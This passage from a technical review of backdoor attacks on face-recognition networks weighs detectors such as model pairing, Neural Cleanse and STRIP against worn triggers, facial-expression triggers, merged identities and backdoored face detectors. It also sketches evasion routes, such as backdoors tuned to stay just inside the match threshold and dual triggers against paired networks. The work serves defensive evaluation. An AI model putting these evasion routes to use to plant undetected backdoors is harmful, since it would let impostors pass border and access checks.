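| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 35 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 43 | 0 | 6 |
| o4-mini-high | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The majority vote found all 27 triggered faces, but with so few images, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10.5% at the 95% confidence level. The vote also flagged six of the 173 clean faces, or 3.5%, which would mean roughly 350 false alarms a day at the gate. In all six cases, Grok, Gemini and Claude outvoted the two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 alone made no mistakes on the faces, so voting did worse than the best model. An operator could not have known in advance which model would be best, and all five have since been superseded.

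The abstract's claim of 100% accuracy in detecting and correcting poisoned images fits the triggered images, but the detector still made mistakes on clean ones. The correction also needs more information than a gate would have. The published algorithm calculates the noise using the person's true identity and a classifier trained only on clean data. The system at the gate is meant to determine that identity, and an operator who had a trustworthy clean network could use it for recognition instead.

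The researchers also point to delays, privacy constraints and usage limits when the models run on an outside company's servers. A border gate would have to send an image of every traveller's face to several companies before opening. Models that run on the operator's own computers would avoid this, but the experiment did not test any.

Unlike the other detectors, TrueBiometric doesn't use the face-recognition network to decide whether to flag an image. It therefore works the same way regardless of whether the backdoor is one-to-one or the network outputs embeddings. But it also can't detect whether a backdoor has activated. It would probably flag Lee with a checkerboard on his cheek even if the network were clean, which is a false alarm under the earlier definition.

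The prompt covers glasses and hats only if they look digitally inserted, so if an attacker chose a real pair of glasses as the trigger, the models would have no visible basis for flagging it. A stricter prompt could cover all glasses, but if 3,000 of the gate's 10,000 daily travellers wore them, it would produce about 3,000 false alarms a day. The experiments did not include accessories that people were actually wearing.

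Make-up falls somewhere in between. The models found all ten examples of digitally applied make-up in PubFig, but five of the six false alarms on faces also came from that collection, in which many of the celebrities presumably wore make-up. The test does not show whether the models could detect a make-up trigger applied before the photograph was taken, which would lack the traces of digital editing.

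In *FIDA*, Chen and colleagues warn against treating glasses, facial hair, make-up or eyebrow shape as suspicious in themselves. These features vary with age, culture and gender expression, so a detector that reacts to them would stop some groups more often than others. They recommend looking for abnormal behaviour in the network instead.

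## Runtime detection by comparing two networks

Model pairing, developed by Unnervik and colleagues, runs two face-recognition networks on the same image and compares their outputs. If Bruce Lee wears the checkerboard, the backdoored network places him near Rowan Atkinson, while the other network still places him near his own photographs. The detector flags the image because the two results are far apart.

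Backdoors enter through the supply chain, so Unnervik suggests getting the two networks from separate sources. An attacker who has compromised only one network cannot control what the other does.

The embeddings of two open-set networks are not directly comparable, so the detector first has to translate one network's embedding into the other's space. Two closed-set classifiers that share a list of identities would not need this step, because the detector would only have to check whether both output the same identity.

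### Translating an embedding

Unnervik and colleagues call the two networks the reference and the probe. The reference network's embedding stays as it is, and the detector translates the probe network's embedding. Either network can take either role, and the reference network does not have to be clean, unlike those in the weight-anomaly test. The translation is

e_trs = W e_prb + c

where e_prb is the probe network's embedding and e_trs is the translated one. W is a table of numbers with one row for each entry of the reference embedding and one column for each entry of the probe embedding, so the two embeddings can differ in length. The vector c shifts the result. The score is the cosine similarity of the translated embedding and the reference network's own embedding, e_ref:

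score = (e_trs · e_ref) / (‖e_trs‖ ‖e_ref‖)

If the score is below a threshold, the detector flags the image. Otherwise the system uses the better network's embedding or an average of the two embeddings.

The following example uses invented embeddings with only two numbers each. W rotates every embedding by 90 degrees, c is zero, and the probe network has the backdoor.

| Image | Probe embedding | After translation | Reference embedding | Score |
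|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.99 |
| Lee with the trigger | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.12 |

Without the translation, the score for Lee's ordinary image would be 0.12, and the detector would wrongly conclude that the networks disagreed.

Unnervik and colleagues trained the translator on FFHQ, a collection of about 70,000 face photographs without names. They chose it because neither network had been trained on it. They ran both networks on each photograph and adjusted W and c to maximize the score. The reference network's embedding serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the images. Training took about 100 batches of 128 images, or roughly 13,000 photographs, and finished in seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

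A tester can also calculate a translation without gradual training by allowing W only to rotate the embeddings. Let X and Y contain the probe and reference embeddings of the same images, one image per row. The rotation that brings XR closest to Y is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. If R must not mirror the space, the tester may need to reverse the sign of one direction in the calculation. The transpose of R translates reference embeddings back into probe embeddings.

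Black-box access is enough only if the operator can obtain the embeddings, so the comparison would not work with an online service that returns only "match" or "no match".

### Why a linear translation is enough

Cosine similarity depends only on the angles between embeddings, so rotating all of a network's embeddings together would leave every similarity and every match unchanged. Training therefore determines how faces lie relative to one another, but not the orientation of the whole arrangement. Two networks can learn the same arrangement and still produce completely different embeddings for the same face. A linear translation can correct for this difference.

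In *Canonical Face Embeddings*, McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021) tested whether separately trained networks learn nearly the same arrangement. They compared ten published face-recognition networks that differed in design, training data and training method. They fitted translations between the networks on 11,856 images and tested them on a much larger set. At a threshold that let through 1% of false matches, the networks on their own accepted 96% of genuine matches on average. When one embedding came from a different network and was linearly translated, the average was 95%. With rotations only, it was 91%. They report that as few as a hundred pairs of embeddings can be enough to calculate a translation.

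In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) found the same with newer networks. They took a face embedding from one network and searched for the same person among embeddings from another. On LFW, the closest result was the right person less than 1% of the time without a translation and about 99% of the time with one. They fitted the translation on images of other people.

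Their explanation is that face images vary in a limited number of ways, such as pose, expression and lighting, and that different networks represent this variation similarly. The relationship between two networks' representations may be non-linear overall, but it is nearly linear for ordinary photographs. More flexible, non-linear translators performed little better.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) also give a theoretical argument in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. They show that for a large family of networks trained to tell inputs apart, the learned representations are equal up to a linear transformation. The proof assumes unlimited data and computation, so the result holds only approximately for real networks.

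Pairing works less well with general-purpose image networks. Rubab and colleagues also translated between networks such as CLIP, which were not trained specifically on faces. At a false match rate of 1%, these pairs accepted 22% to 32% of genuine matches on average, depending on the dataset, compared with 64% to 97% for pairs of face-recognition networks.

### How the researchers tested it

Unnervik and colleagues used two kinds of network. They trained FaceNet themselves on CASIA-WebFace, both with and without backdoors. They took the other network, already trained, from InsightFace, an open-source face-recognition project, and did not add a backdoor to it. They believe it is a MobileFaceNet, a compact design, trained on 42 million images of 600,000 people.

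Each backdoored FaceNet had a one-to-one backdoor with a randomly chosen impostor and victim. The researchers kept only the networks that scored at least 80% on the four measures described earlier, including the attack success rate. This left 23 networks triggered by the large checkerboard and 6 triggered by the small square.

They paired each of these networks with a clean FaceNet, the InsightFace network or another backdoored FaceNet. For each pair, they chose thresholds that would flag 0.1%, 1% or 5% of ordinary FFHQ photographs. They tested each pair on images of the impostor wearing the trigger. As a control, they tested pairs without a backdoor on the same kind of images.

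In the published tables, FNR is the false alarm rate and FPR is the miss rate, because a harmless image counts as the positive case. Unnervik's thesis reports the same results as FNMR and FMR.

### Reading one row

The following table covers the small trigger, with FaceNet as the reference network and InsightFace as the probe. The columns show the three threshold settings.

| | 0.1% setting | 1% setting | 5% setting |
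|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images flagged | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Triggered images missed, backdoored FaceNet | 80.03% | 33.16% | 4.88% |
| Triggered images flagged, clean FaceNet | 0.00% | 1.67% | 29.17% |

At the 0.1% setting, the detector almost never flags an honest traveller, but it misses the impostor in four out of five attempts. At the 1% setting, it misses him in one out of three. At the 5% setting, it catches him in about 95% of attempts, but at the gate in the earlier examples it would also flag about 500 honest travellers a day.

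The last row shows another drawback of the 5% setting. The clean pair flagged 29.17% of the images with a trigger, although it had no backdoor to activate. At the 1% setting, the backdoored pair was 40 times as likely as the clean pair to flag a triggered image. At the 5% setting, it was only about three times as likely, so a flag on someone with a strange patch on their face is much weaker evidence of a backdoor.

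### Results for all the pairs

The table shows the miss rates for every combination tested, with "B" for a backdoored network.

| Trigger | Reference | Probe | 0.1% setting | 1% setting | 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | FaceNet (B) | FaceNet (B) | 76.53% | 31.17% | 1.99% |
| Large | FaceNet (B) | FaceNet | 14.48% | 0.56% | 0.00% |
| Large | FaceNet (B) | InsightFace | 75.60% | 36.63% | 1.93% |
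| Large | FaceNet | FaceNet (B) | 43.31% | 1.54% | 0.00% |
| Large | InsightFace | FaceNet (B) | 91.25% | 49.30% | 12.78% |
| Small | FaceNet (B) | FaceNet (B) | 42.88% | 12.24% | 3.61% |
| Small | FaceNet (B) | FaceNet | 47.40% | 11.10% | 4.22% |
| Small | FaceNet (B) | InsightFace | 80.03% | 33.16% | 4.88% |
| Small | FaceNet | FaceNet (B) | 36.96% | 13.21% | 4.43% |
| Small | InsightFace | FaceNet (B) | 77.17% | 32.38% | 6.55% |
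| Average | | | 58.56% | 22.13% | 4.04% |

Unnervik and colleagues call the 0.1% setting unusable. At the 1% setting, the detector missed 22.13% of triggered images on average and nearly half in the worst case. The worst case used the large trigger with InsightFace as the reference network, and this combination was also the worst at the other two settings.

The average miss rate varied widely with the partner network. At the 1% setting, a backdoored FaceNet had an average miss rate of 6.6% when paired with a clean FaceNet and 37.9% when paired with InsightFace. This is probably because two FaceNets trained on the same data agree closely on ordinary images, so the threshold can be high enough to flag even moderate disagreement. FaceNet and InsightFace probably disagree more often on harmless images, so the threshold has to be lower.

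The detector worked best with two networks of the same design, trained on the same data by the same people, but such networks are also the most likely to have the same backdoor. The pairs with InsightFace are closer to the intended use, in which the networks come from two independent suppliers, so their results are a better guide to what an operator could expect.

Some of the misses may be harmless, because the selection rule allowed up to 20% of attacks to fail. Failed attacks could therefore account for much of the 22.13% average miss rate, but they are unlikely to account for a rate of 49.30%.

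In the clean pairs, the detector flagged none of the triggered images at the 0.1% setting, at most 4.17% at the 1% setting, and between 13.33% and 31.10% at the 5% setting. One possible cause of these false alarms is that the trigger hides part of the face, which may affect the two networks differently. Another is that the researchers set the thresholds on FFHQ but took the triggered images from CASIA-WebFace. The two causes are hard to separate because the researchers do not report how often the detector flagged the same photographs without the trigger. All the clean pairs combined FaceNet with InsightFace, so the false alarm rate on triggered images is unknown for a pair of clean FaceNets.

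Rubab and colleagues fitted translations between face-recognition networks on one photo collection and tested them on another. The closest match was the right person in 87% to 99% of cases, so the translations mostly carried over. An operator would face a similar change of images when moving the detector from a public collection to the camera at the gate, and should still set the threshold on images from that camera.

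All of these results come from one research group and two network designs. Unnervik and colleagues presented the work at a workshop of NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference, and Unnervik has published the code. A brief search found no replications or successors from 2025 or 2026. *From Detection to Correction* also combines several networks, but it uses vision-language models to look for visible triggers rather than comparing face embeddings.

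### When both networks have a backdoor

Unnervik and colleagues claim that neither network has to be clean as long as the backdoors differ. Suppose the first network misidentifies Lee as Atkinson when he wears the checkerboard, and the second network has a backdoor for two other people. When Lee wears the checkerboard, the second network still recognises him because its backdoor stays inactive, so the two networks disagree.

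The experiment supports the claim, with some reservations. When both networks were backdoored FaceNets, the miss rate at the 1% setting was 12.24% for the small trigger, about the same as when one FaceNet was clean. For the large trigger, it was 31.17%, compared with 0.56% and 1.54% with a clean partner. The researchers do not explain this increase. They also did not test two backdoored networks of different designs, because InsightFace was always clean.

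The following table shows what should happen when Lee wears the checkerboard if both backdoors work perfectly. The first network always identifies him as Atkinson.

| Difference between the two backdoors | Second network's result | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Atkinson | no |
| Different impostor | Lee | yes |
| Different victim | a third person | yes |
| Different trigger | Lee | yes, unless he also wears the second trigger |

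If both networks have the same backdoor, they make the same mistake and the detector raises no alarm. Unnervik and colleagues conclude that an attacker would need to plant exactly the same backdoor in both networks. But the last row suggests that two backdoors with the same impostor and victim but different triggers may be enough. Lee could wear both triggers at once, the checkerboard and, say, a particular pair of glasses. Both backdoors might then activate, and both networks would take him for Atkinson. The experiments did not include this attack.

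The researchers expect matching backdoors to be difficult to plant because the networks can come from different suppliers. However, different suppliers often train on the same public data. The ten networks that McNeely-White and colleagues downloaded had been trained on only five datasets. If an attacker has poisoned one of these datasets before the suppliers download it, several independent suppliers could unknowingly train the same backdoor into their networks. The operator should therefore check that the two networks have different training data as well as different suppliers, although it may have to rely on what the suppliers disclose.

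### Is a better backdoor easier to catch?

Unnervik and colleagues suggest that the detector may work best against the most successful backdoors. A perfect backdoor would give Lee Atkinson's embedding, while the clean network would still give him his own. The score would be as low as if the two networks had been shown two different people. When the researchers did show each network a different person, the scores were fairly well separated from those for ordinary images. A weak backdoor moves Lee's embedding only part of the way to Atkinson's, so the score drops less.

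The embeddings from two pairs were examined in detail. In one, the backdoor worked well, and most triggered images scored about as low as images of two different people would. In the other, the triggered images moved away from the victim rather than towards him, and the victim's own images did not form a group. The detector may fail on a network like this, but the attack would probably fail too.

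The miss rates do not clearly support the idea that more successful backdoors are easier to detect. Across all training attempts, the large trigger produced much more successful backdoors than the small one. It was easier to detect with a clean FaceNet as the partner, but with InsightFace it had higher miss rates at the 1% setting, at 36.63% and 49.30%, compared with 33.16% and 32.38% for the small trigger. This comparison is only a rough test because the researchers had already removed the weakest backdoors, which probably made the remaining ones more alike. They describe the idea as a hypothesis and leave testing it to future work.

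The argument is also flawed because an attacker doesn't need to reproduce the victim's embedding exactly. The system accepts any embedding that is close enough. In the earlier example, Lee and Atkinson were 1.32 apart, an angle of about 108.7°. A match requires a distance below 0.25, or an angle below 41.4°. A backdoor that moves Lee's embedding only just within this limit could leave it 67.3° from its original position.

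With a perfect translation, the score would then be about 0.39, compared with −0.32 for an exact copy of Atkinson's embedding. Both attacks would succeed, but the less accurate copy would be harder to detect. Whether a score of 0.39 avoids an alarm depends on the pair's threshold. An attacker who expects model pairing could train the backdoor to exploit this, and the experiments did not cover such an attacker.

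### Cost and other limits

Running the second network roughly doubles the computation if the two networks are similar in size. The translation adds little, so the total is much less than BackdoorIDS needs to process its masked versions of each image.

The weaker network limits the pair's performance. If it handles poor lighting or turned heads badly, it will disagree with the better network on harmless images. The operator then has to either accept more false alarms or lower the threshold and miss more attacks.

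Unnervik and colleagues present the method as suitable for all-to-one backdoors too, and nothing in the procedure depends on who the impostor is, but they tested it only on one-to-one backdoors. They also added the triggers digitally to existing photographs, so the results do not show how well the detector works with objects that people wear in front of a camera.

Some systems could compare two networks without a translator. A border gate has both a live image and a passport photograph, so each network can compare these images in its own embedding space. The gate would open only if both networks found a match. In the example, the clean network would reject Lee because his face does not match Atkinson's passport. The published experiments do not compare model pairing with this simpler rule. Translation is more useful where the system stores only one network's embeddings, or where the operator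 wants to detect disagreement before looking for a match.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm does not show which network is at fault. If the operator has good reason to trust one of them, they can suspect the other. Otherwise, either network could be backdoored, or the disagreement could be an ordinary recognition error.

Unnervik and colleagues recommend archiving the image for further examination and quarantining the pair. Quarantining it after every flag would not be practical at a busy gate, because at the 1% setting the first false alarm would probably come within the first few hundred travellers. The operator therefore needs a way to check whether a flag is genuine:

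1. Refuse the automatic match and have an officer identify the traveller. If the officer establishes that the traveller is Lee, the network that placed him near Atkinson made the mistake.
2. Take another photograph under the same conditions, and then one without any removable item such as glasses or a sticker. If the disagreement persists in the first photograph and disappears in the second, the item may be a trigger.
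3. Run a third network on the original image. If it agrees with one of the first two, the remaining network is the likely culprit.
4. Search the suspect network for a trigger that turns this impostor into this victim.

The researchers suggest using more than two networks in future work but have not tested this. A third network could also help show which of the two identities is the impostor and which is the victim, but it would mislead the operator if it had the same backdoor as the suspect network.

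The fourth step would make the one-to-one version of Neural Cleanse practical, because an alarm that points to two people leaves only two ordered pairs to search, compared with millions before deployment. If the officer has identified the traveller, only one pair remains. The search would still have to be adapted to embeddings.

Photographs of the impostor without the trigger may provide further evidence. Unnervik and colleagues found that, in the pair with the effective backdoor, the networks also disagreed somewhat about these photographs, apparently because planting the backdoor had damaged the backdoored network's ability to recognise that person. An operator could run both networks on older photographs of the traveller and compare the scores with those of other people. An unusually low score would support the suspicion, but a normal one would not rule out a backdoor, because a more carefully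 trained network might not show this damage.

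## Backdoors that do not fit the detectors' assumptions

Model pairing assumes little about the trigger's appearance, because it only compares the results of two networks. Most other detectors work only if the trigger or the backdoor has certain properties. The table lists common assumptions and some of the methods that depend on them.

| Assumption | Methods that depend on it |
|---|---|
| The trigger covers little of the image | Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect, DECREE, SentiNet |
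| The trigger looks the same every time | Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect, DECREE |
| The trigger is foreign to a face | Spectral signatures, activation clustering, TrueBiometric |
| The backdoor works for anyone | Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect, DECREE, STRIP, SentiNet |
| The backdoor is in the network that computes embeddings | Nearly all methods, including model pairing |

Researchers have built backdoors that break each of these assumptions, and in some cases they have also run detectors on them.

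### Objects that people wear

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Emily Wenger and colleagues tested four detection methods on triggers that people can wear. They used a phone to take 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. Of these, 535 showed no trigger, and the other 2,670 showed one of seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings.

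The researchers adapted published face networks into closed-set classifiers that recognised the ten volunteers. A quarter of the training images showed someone wearing the trigger object and were labelled with the victim's name. The backdoor worked for anyone who wore the object, and each volunteer was the victim in turn.

In networks using the VGG16 design, six of the objects had average success rates of 98% to 100%. The earrings reached only 69%, because the networks relied mostly on features near the centre of the face. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the rate rose to 99%. Sunglasses and bandanas worked more than 95% of the time in networks that recognised up to 500 people.

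The table shows the share of backdoored networks that Neural Cleanse detected, the share of poisoned training images that spectral signatures and activation clustering detected, and the share of triggered images that STRIP detected. Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small trigger. Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for unusual groups of training images. STRIP blends each image with others and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

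| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

STRIP missed almost no digital triggers in its developers' tests. When Wenger and colleagues tested it on images with worn objects, it missed 59% to 89% of them, even with an allowed false alarm rate of 5%. They explain that a real object fades when the detector blends the image with another, while a bright digital pattern remains visible. The network's predictions then vary as much for the image with the faded object as they would for a clean image.

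Spectral signatures and activation clustering both rely on poisoned images producing different activations from clean ones. When the trigger was an object the person wore, the activations were often similar, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86. The researchers suggest that the networks already represent such objects because similar things appear in ordinary photographs. Activation clustering also had a false alarm rate of 58% to 74%, too high for a developer to simply discard the flagged images. Removing the images flagged by spectral signatures and retraining the network lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points.

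The high proportion of poisoned images may also have contributed to these failures. By the figures given, the victim's name had about 143 poisoned images and roughly 43 clean ones, so about 77% were poisoned. Both methods work best when poisoned images are a minority, so the experiment does not show how well they would find a few photographs of people in sunglasses among many clean ones.

Neural Cleanse detected 10 of the 60 backdoored networks. It detected none of those triggered by tattoos, which are much smaller than a bandana, so trigger size alone does not explain the misses. The networks recognized only ten identities, which may have made large triggers harder to detect than in networks that recognize many.

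### Filters and facial expressions

A trigger can also be a change to the face itself. *FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) used four filters from the photo app FaceApp and four natural expressions as triggers. The filters altered 78% to 88% of the image and looked different on every face. The researchers argue that expressions are especially concerning at border gates, where travellers may have to remove glasses and hats but usually get no instructions about their facial expression.

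They trained closed-set networks, again with ten people each. The expressions worked for anyone, but each filter worked for only one impostor. The table gives the attack success rates at the higher of the two poisoning rates they tried, and the share of triggered images that each of two methods detected. STRIP's false alarm rate was 1%.

| Trigger | Works for | Attack success | Activation clustering | STRIP | Neural Cleanse named the victim |
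|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | anyone | 90% | 0% | 0% | no |
| Arched eyebrows | anyone | 70% | 10% | 20% | yes |
| Narrowed eyes | anyone | 60% | 10% | 20% | no |
| Slightly open mouth | anyone | 80% | 60% | 30% | no |
| Old-age filter | one impostor | 85% | 0% | 0% | no |
| Young-age filter | one impostor | 95% | 10% | 0% | no |
| Make-up filter | one impostor | 68% | 0% | 0% | no |
| Smile filter | one impostor | 89% | 68% | 0% | no |

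Spectral signatures clearly separated the poisoned images from the clean ones only for the slightly open mouth.

These figures are rough because the samples were small. The researchers tested ten triggered images for each expression and, judging by the percentages, about twenty for each filter. If STRIP detects none of ten smiles, its true detection rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

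STRIP's failure on the filters also has two possible causes. The filters change the whole face, and their backdoors are one-to-one, which makes them harder for STRIP to detect in any case. The expressions work for anyone, so they are a better test of whether STRIP needs a fixed trigger. STRIP detected at most 30% of them.

Neural Cleanse flagged a suspected victim in all eight networks but found the correct victim in only one. An operator might still have rejected the other seven because a victim was flagged, even though it was the wrong one. Sarkar and colleagues do not report Neural Cleanse's results on clean networks, so it is unclear whether flagging a victim indicated a backdoor at all.

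They also tested NNoculation, which retrains a copy of the suspect network on noisy images to weaken the backdoor, then flags images on which the copy and the original disagree. With the smile as the trigger, the attack success rate was still 70% to 90% after retraining, so the copy would usually have made the same mistake as the original. With the old-age filter, the rate fell to 20% or less, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from about 90% to between 61% and 69%. A retrained copy of the suspect network is therefore a poor substitute for an independent second network in model pairing.

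Model pairing with an independent network should still work in principle against a smile trigger, because a clean network recognises a person whether or not they smile, but Unnervik and colleagues tested it only with a checkerboard and a white square. Methods that look for a suspicious object are unlikely to detect a smile. The accessory search by Raj and colleagues does not include smiles, and a vision-language model would probably not report one as unusual.

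In *Backdoors hidden in facial features*, Xue, He and colleagues also hide the trigger in facial features instead of using an accessory such as purple sunglasses. An attacker can log in as someone else while legitimate users still use the system normally.

Ordinary triggers have a drawback for the attacker, because honest people can activate the backdoor by accident. If a smile activates an all-to-one backdoor, the network will misidentify many people who smile. A tester could discover this with a standard accuracy test, provided the photographs show a range of expressions. Wenger and colleagues observed a similar effect with a backdoor triggered by bandanas, which more than half of 26 other accessories, including hats and headbands, activated over 50% of the time. They found that an attacker can reduce these accidental activations but not eliminate them. Only the impostor's own smile or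 hat would reveal a one-to-one backdoor in this way.

### Chosen people and no added trigger

In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) describe backdoors that need no trigger apart from a person's natural face. One version makes the network treat two chosen people as the same person. The other stops the network from matching two photographs of a chosen person. Both work on open-set networks, and the researchers tested them on FaceNet.

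A backdoor that merged Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson made the network match photographs of the two in 98.47% of cases. Three other pairs of very different-looking celebrities gave similar results. For randomly chosen pairs, the average was 94.82% on LFW. It fell to 77.48% on a harder version of LFW that led to a stricter threshold for a match. Hiding each of ten celebrities in turn succeeded in 97.02% to 98.31% of comparisons.

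General accuracy hardly changed. Merging a random pair lowered it from 99.35% to 99.30% on LFW, and hiding all ten celebrities in the same network lowered it to 98.87%. An accuracy test would show almost no sign of the backdoors unless it included the chosen people.

Zehavi and colleagues argue that detectors designed to find triggers do not apply to these backdoors, but they did not run any of them. The argument is convincing for Neural Cleanse and DECREE, which look for a pattern that affects many faces, and for SentiNet and STRIP, because the impostor's face carries no separate trigger that could be moved to another person or survive blending.

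A simpler offline test may work better here than against a triggered one-to-one backdoor. The tester can compute an average embedding for each person in a large photo collection and look for different people who match. The 10,575 identities in CASIA-WebFace form about 56 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can compare in seconds, whereas searching for a trigger for every pair could take centuries. The tester would still have to examine lookalikes and people who appear under two names, and the test would fail if either of the chosen people was missing from the collection. The tester could also look for hidden people by comparing the embeddings of each person's photographs with one another.

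The weight-anomaly test could also apply, because the attack changes only the last layer, which Unnervik and Marcel examined in FaceNet. No published result shows whether the test would detect the change. Zehavi and colleagues found that a different check of the weights reveals the basic attack, but they also describe a version that evades that check. In general, attackers who know which detector an operator uses can adapt their backdoor to it.

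At runtime, model pairing might detect a merged pair, but the signal could be weaker than with a triggered backdoor. The two people's embeddings meet about halfway between their original positions. If those positions were at right angles, as is typical for unrelated faces, each embedding would turn by about 45°, and with a perfect translation the score would fall from 1 to about 0.71. A triggered backdoor that moved one person's embedding all the way to the other's would reduce the score to about 0. Whether 0.71 raises an alarm depends on the threshold.

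If a backdoor hides someone on a watchlist, a camera system searching a crowd reports no match for them. A runtime detector that checks images only when the system reports a match would never examine that person's image.

*A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes a network that confirms a match whenever one of the two faces is the attacker's, so the attacker can pass as any user. The backdoor has no particular victim for a detector to identify. A tester who tried the attacker's photograph would notice the false matches immediately, but would have no reason to choose that photograph.

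### Open-set networks need different attacks

Detectors developed for closed-set networks are also built on the assumption that attacks on open-set networks work the same way. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that closed-set attacks worked in basic classification but performed poorly in complex open-set recognition. They therefore developed a training method for open-set backdoors and tested it with digital and physical triggers.

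Le Roux and colleagues found, more worryingly, that backdoors planted by data poisoning alone also worked on open-set networks. They describe the method of Voth and colleagues as requiring control over the training procedure as well as the training data. With a small random patch as the trigger, the embedding network matched different people in 97.8% of cases when the poisoned images had false labels, but in only 4.1% when the labels were correct. Differences like this between attacks may explain part of the disagreement, though the two groups also used different networks and training settings.

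If a detector has been tested only on closed-set networks, its published miss rate may describe backdoors that would hardly work in a deployed system, and the backdoors that do work there may leave different traces. Anyone who adapts the detector to embeddings also has to check that the backdoors in the new test work. Otherwise, the detector could appear to miss attacks that never activated.

Even model pairing, which works with embeddings, has not been fully tested in an open-set setting. Le Roux and colleagues classify one-to-one backdoors of this kind as closed-set attacks, because the attacker chooses the impostor and the victim from the identities used in training. They expect model pairing to work on their all-to-one backdoors too, but did not test this. They also state that at least one network must be known to be clean, which is a stricter condition than Unnervik and colleagues set.

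Le Roux and colleagues tested one defence on open-set networks, called Early Identity Pruning. They noticed that networks usually learn a poisoned identity faster than a normal one, so their method removes the ten identities that the network learns fastest, one every 500 batches, early in training. Across five network designs, it removed the poisoned identity and prevented the backdoor from forming, and final accuracy was similar to that of a normally trained network. Only a developer who controls the training can use this method, so it does not help someone who buys a finished network.

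### Backdoors in other parts of the system

The embedding network can be clean while another part of the system has a backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues combined two face detectors, two antispoofing networks and five embedding networks into 20 complete systems, and tested 15 attack scenarios. Each backdoor was in only one of a system's three networks. As in the insider attack described earlier, one person enrolled with the trigger and another later presented the same trigger.

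To measure an attack on the whole system, they multiplied the shares of cases that got through each step:

survival rate = share of faces found × share accepted as live × share of pairs matched

The table shows results for one of the 20 systems. The wave is a faint striped pattern across the face or, in the false-face attack, within a small square.

| Backdoored network | Trigger | Faces found | Accepted as live | Pairs matched | Survival rate |
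|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face detector, wrong landmarks | wave | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Face detector, false face | wave | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| Antispoofing | wave | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Antispoofing | glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Antispoofing | patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Embedding | wave | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Embedding | patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |

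The most successful attack targeted the face detector. When the trigger was present, the backdoored detector placed the eyes and other landmarks as if the face had been rotated by 30°, so the alignment step turned the face the wrong way. The embedding network, which had no backdoor, then matched different people in 98.3% of cases. The researchers suggest that the later networks failed because they had never encountered such distorted faces.

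In the false-face attack, the backdoored detector reported a face where there was only a pattern. The system then matched the insider's pattern to the attacker's. The embedding network made no real mistake, because the two images were nearly the same.

The wave also caused many false matches when only the antispoofing network had a backdoor. The clean embedding network matched 89.6% of pairs, compared with 95.3% for the backdoored one. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from fake faces and the second from live faces. Even so, they suggest that the wave itself makes faces hard to tell apart and that the backdoor adds relatively little. With a small patch, the match rate was 2.9% for the clean network and 97.8% for the backdoored one. A high attack success rate therefore can't be attributed to a backdoor without comparing it with the rate for a clean network.

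In the first five rows, an offline test that examined only the embedding network should return "clean". That verdict would be correct, but the attack in the first row would still succeed in 93.4% of cases. The operator therefore needs to test the face detector and the antispoofing network separately. Methods for embedding networks or classifiers with many identities do not transfer easily to these networks. A face detector, for example, returns positions instead of an identity or an embedding.

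The outlier rule in Neural Cleanse cannot work on an antispoofing network, which has only two classes, "live" and "fake". If the mask sizes for the two classes are 20 and 100, the median is 60 and both sizes are 40 away from it. The MAD is then 40, and both classes get an index of 40 / (1.4826 × 40), or about 0.67. Any two different sizes give the same index, so it never exceeds the cutoff of 2. A tester would have to compare the mask sizes with those of clean antispoofing networks instead.

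Model pairing has a related weakness if both embedding networks receive their images from the same face detector, because both would get the wrongly rotated face, or the pattern in place of a face. The networks might disagree about such an unusual image, but nobody has tested this.

A second face detector would be a more direct check. Le Roux and colleagues used one, but only to measure how far the landmarks moved. In the attack with a survival rate of 93.4%, the average difference between the two detectors' landmarks was 14.7 on clean faces and 125.7 on triggered ones. The difference is so much larger on triggered faces that an operator could probably use it to raise an alarm. In the false-face attack, a clean second detector should find no face where the first one reports the pattern as a face.

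Some of these attacks also work in front of a camera. With a printed pattern, the false-face attack had a survival rate above 95%, while the landmark attack was unstable. Another backdoor, trained into an embedding network, responded to a beige sticky note. In a test with ten people over two days, its survival rate was about 70% for images from the same day but only about 20% for images from different days, probably because conditions such as the lighting had changed.

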